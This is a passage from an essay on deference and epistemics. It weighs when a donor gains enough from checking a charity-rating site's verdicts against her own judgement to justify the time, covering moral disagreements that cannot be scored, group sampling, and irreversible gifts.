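Suppose the decisions were about whether to put the comfort of dying patients ahead of schooling for poor children. Reports could show how many patients had less pain and how many children learnt to read, but not which result mattered more. The record would still show 12 disagreements, but she would have no way to score them. Whichever person's answers she used as the key, the other would be wrong in all 12. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* similarly notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively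 correct answer. She can keep score on the factual parts, but a friend who predicts reading scores well may be no better than she is at weighing them against pain.

Even when she learns the outcomes, the record is only as good as her way of scoring them. If she scored them by spending ratios, the site's tick would look very reliable.

### When checking is worth the time

All this takes up time the signal was meant to save. If each judgement takes an evening, the record takes 40 evenings. In the earlier example, the former nurse gained 20 good choices in a thousand by following her own view on clinics. If she makes ten gifts a year, that is one better gift every five years. For gifts of $200, the record isn't worth the time if she only wants accuracy. A foundation that makes a thousand grants a year could make 20 better grants each year with the same amount of checking.

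She could save time by judging first on only one gift in ten. But if she disagreed with her friend as often as in the record, she would wait more than three years on average to find one disagreement. Sampling works better for a group. If a hundred donors each checked one gift a year and shared their results, they would have about 30 disagreements a year to learn from. *Tools for deferring gracefully* similarly argues that an investigation may be worthwhile for a group that can then rely on it, even if it isn't worthwhile for any one person. Each donor would probably prefer that somebody else spend the evening checking, so the group may have to take turns or pay someone.

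Checking is also more useful after a change, such as in the site's formula or in the money that depends on its tick, because the old record may no longer apply. It is more useful before an irreversible decision too, so a donor leaving her house to a charity has more reason to read its reports than one giving $20 at the door.

All these calculations treat time spent judging as time lost. Howell and Hills would count some of it as well spent, because the donor is learning to see why people need her help. This practice matters most for someone who hasn't yet learnt to judge, such as an eighteen-year-old making her first donations.
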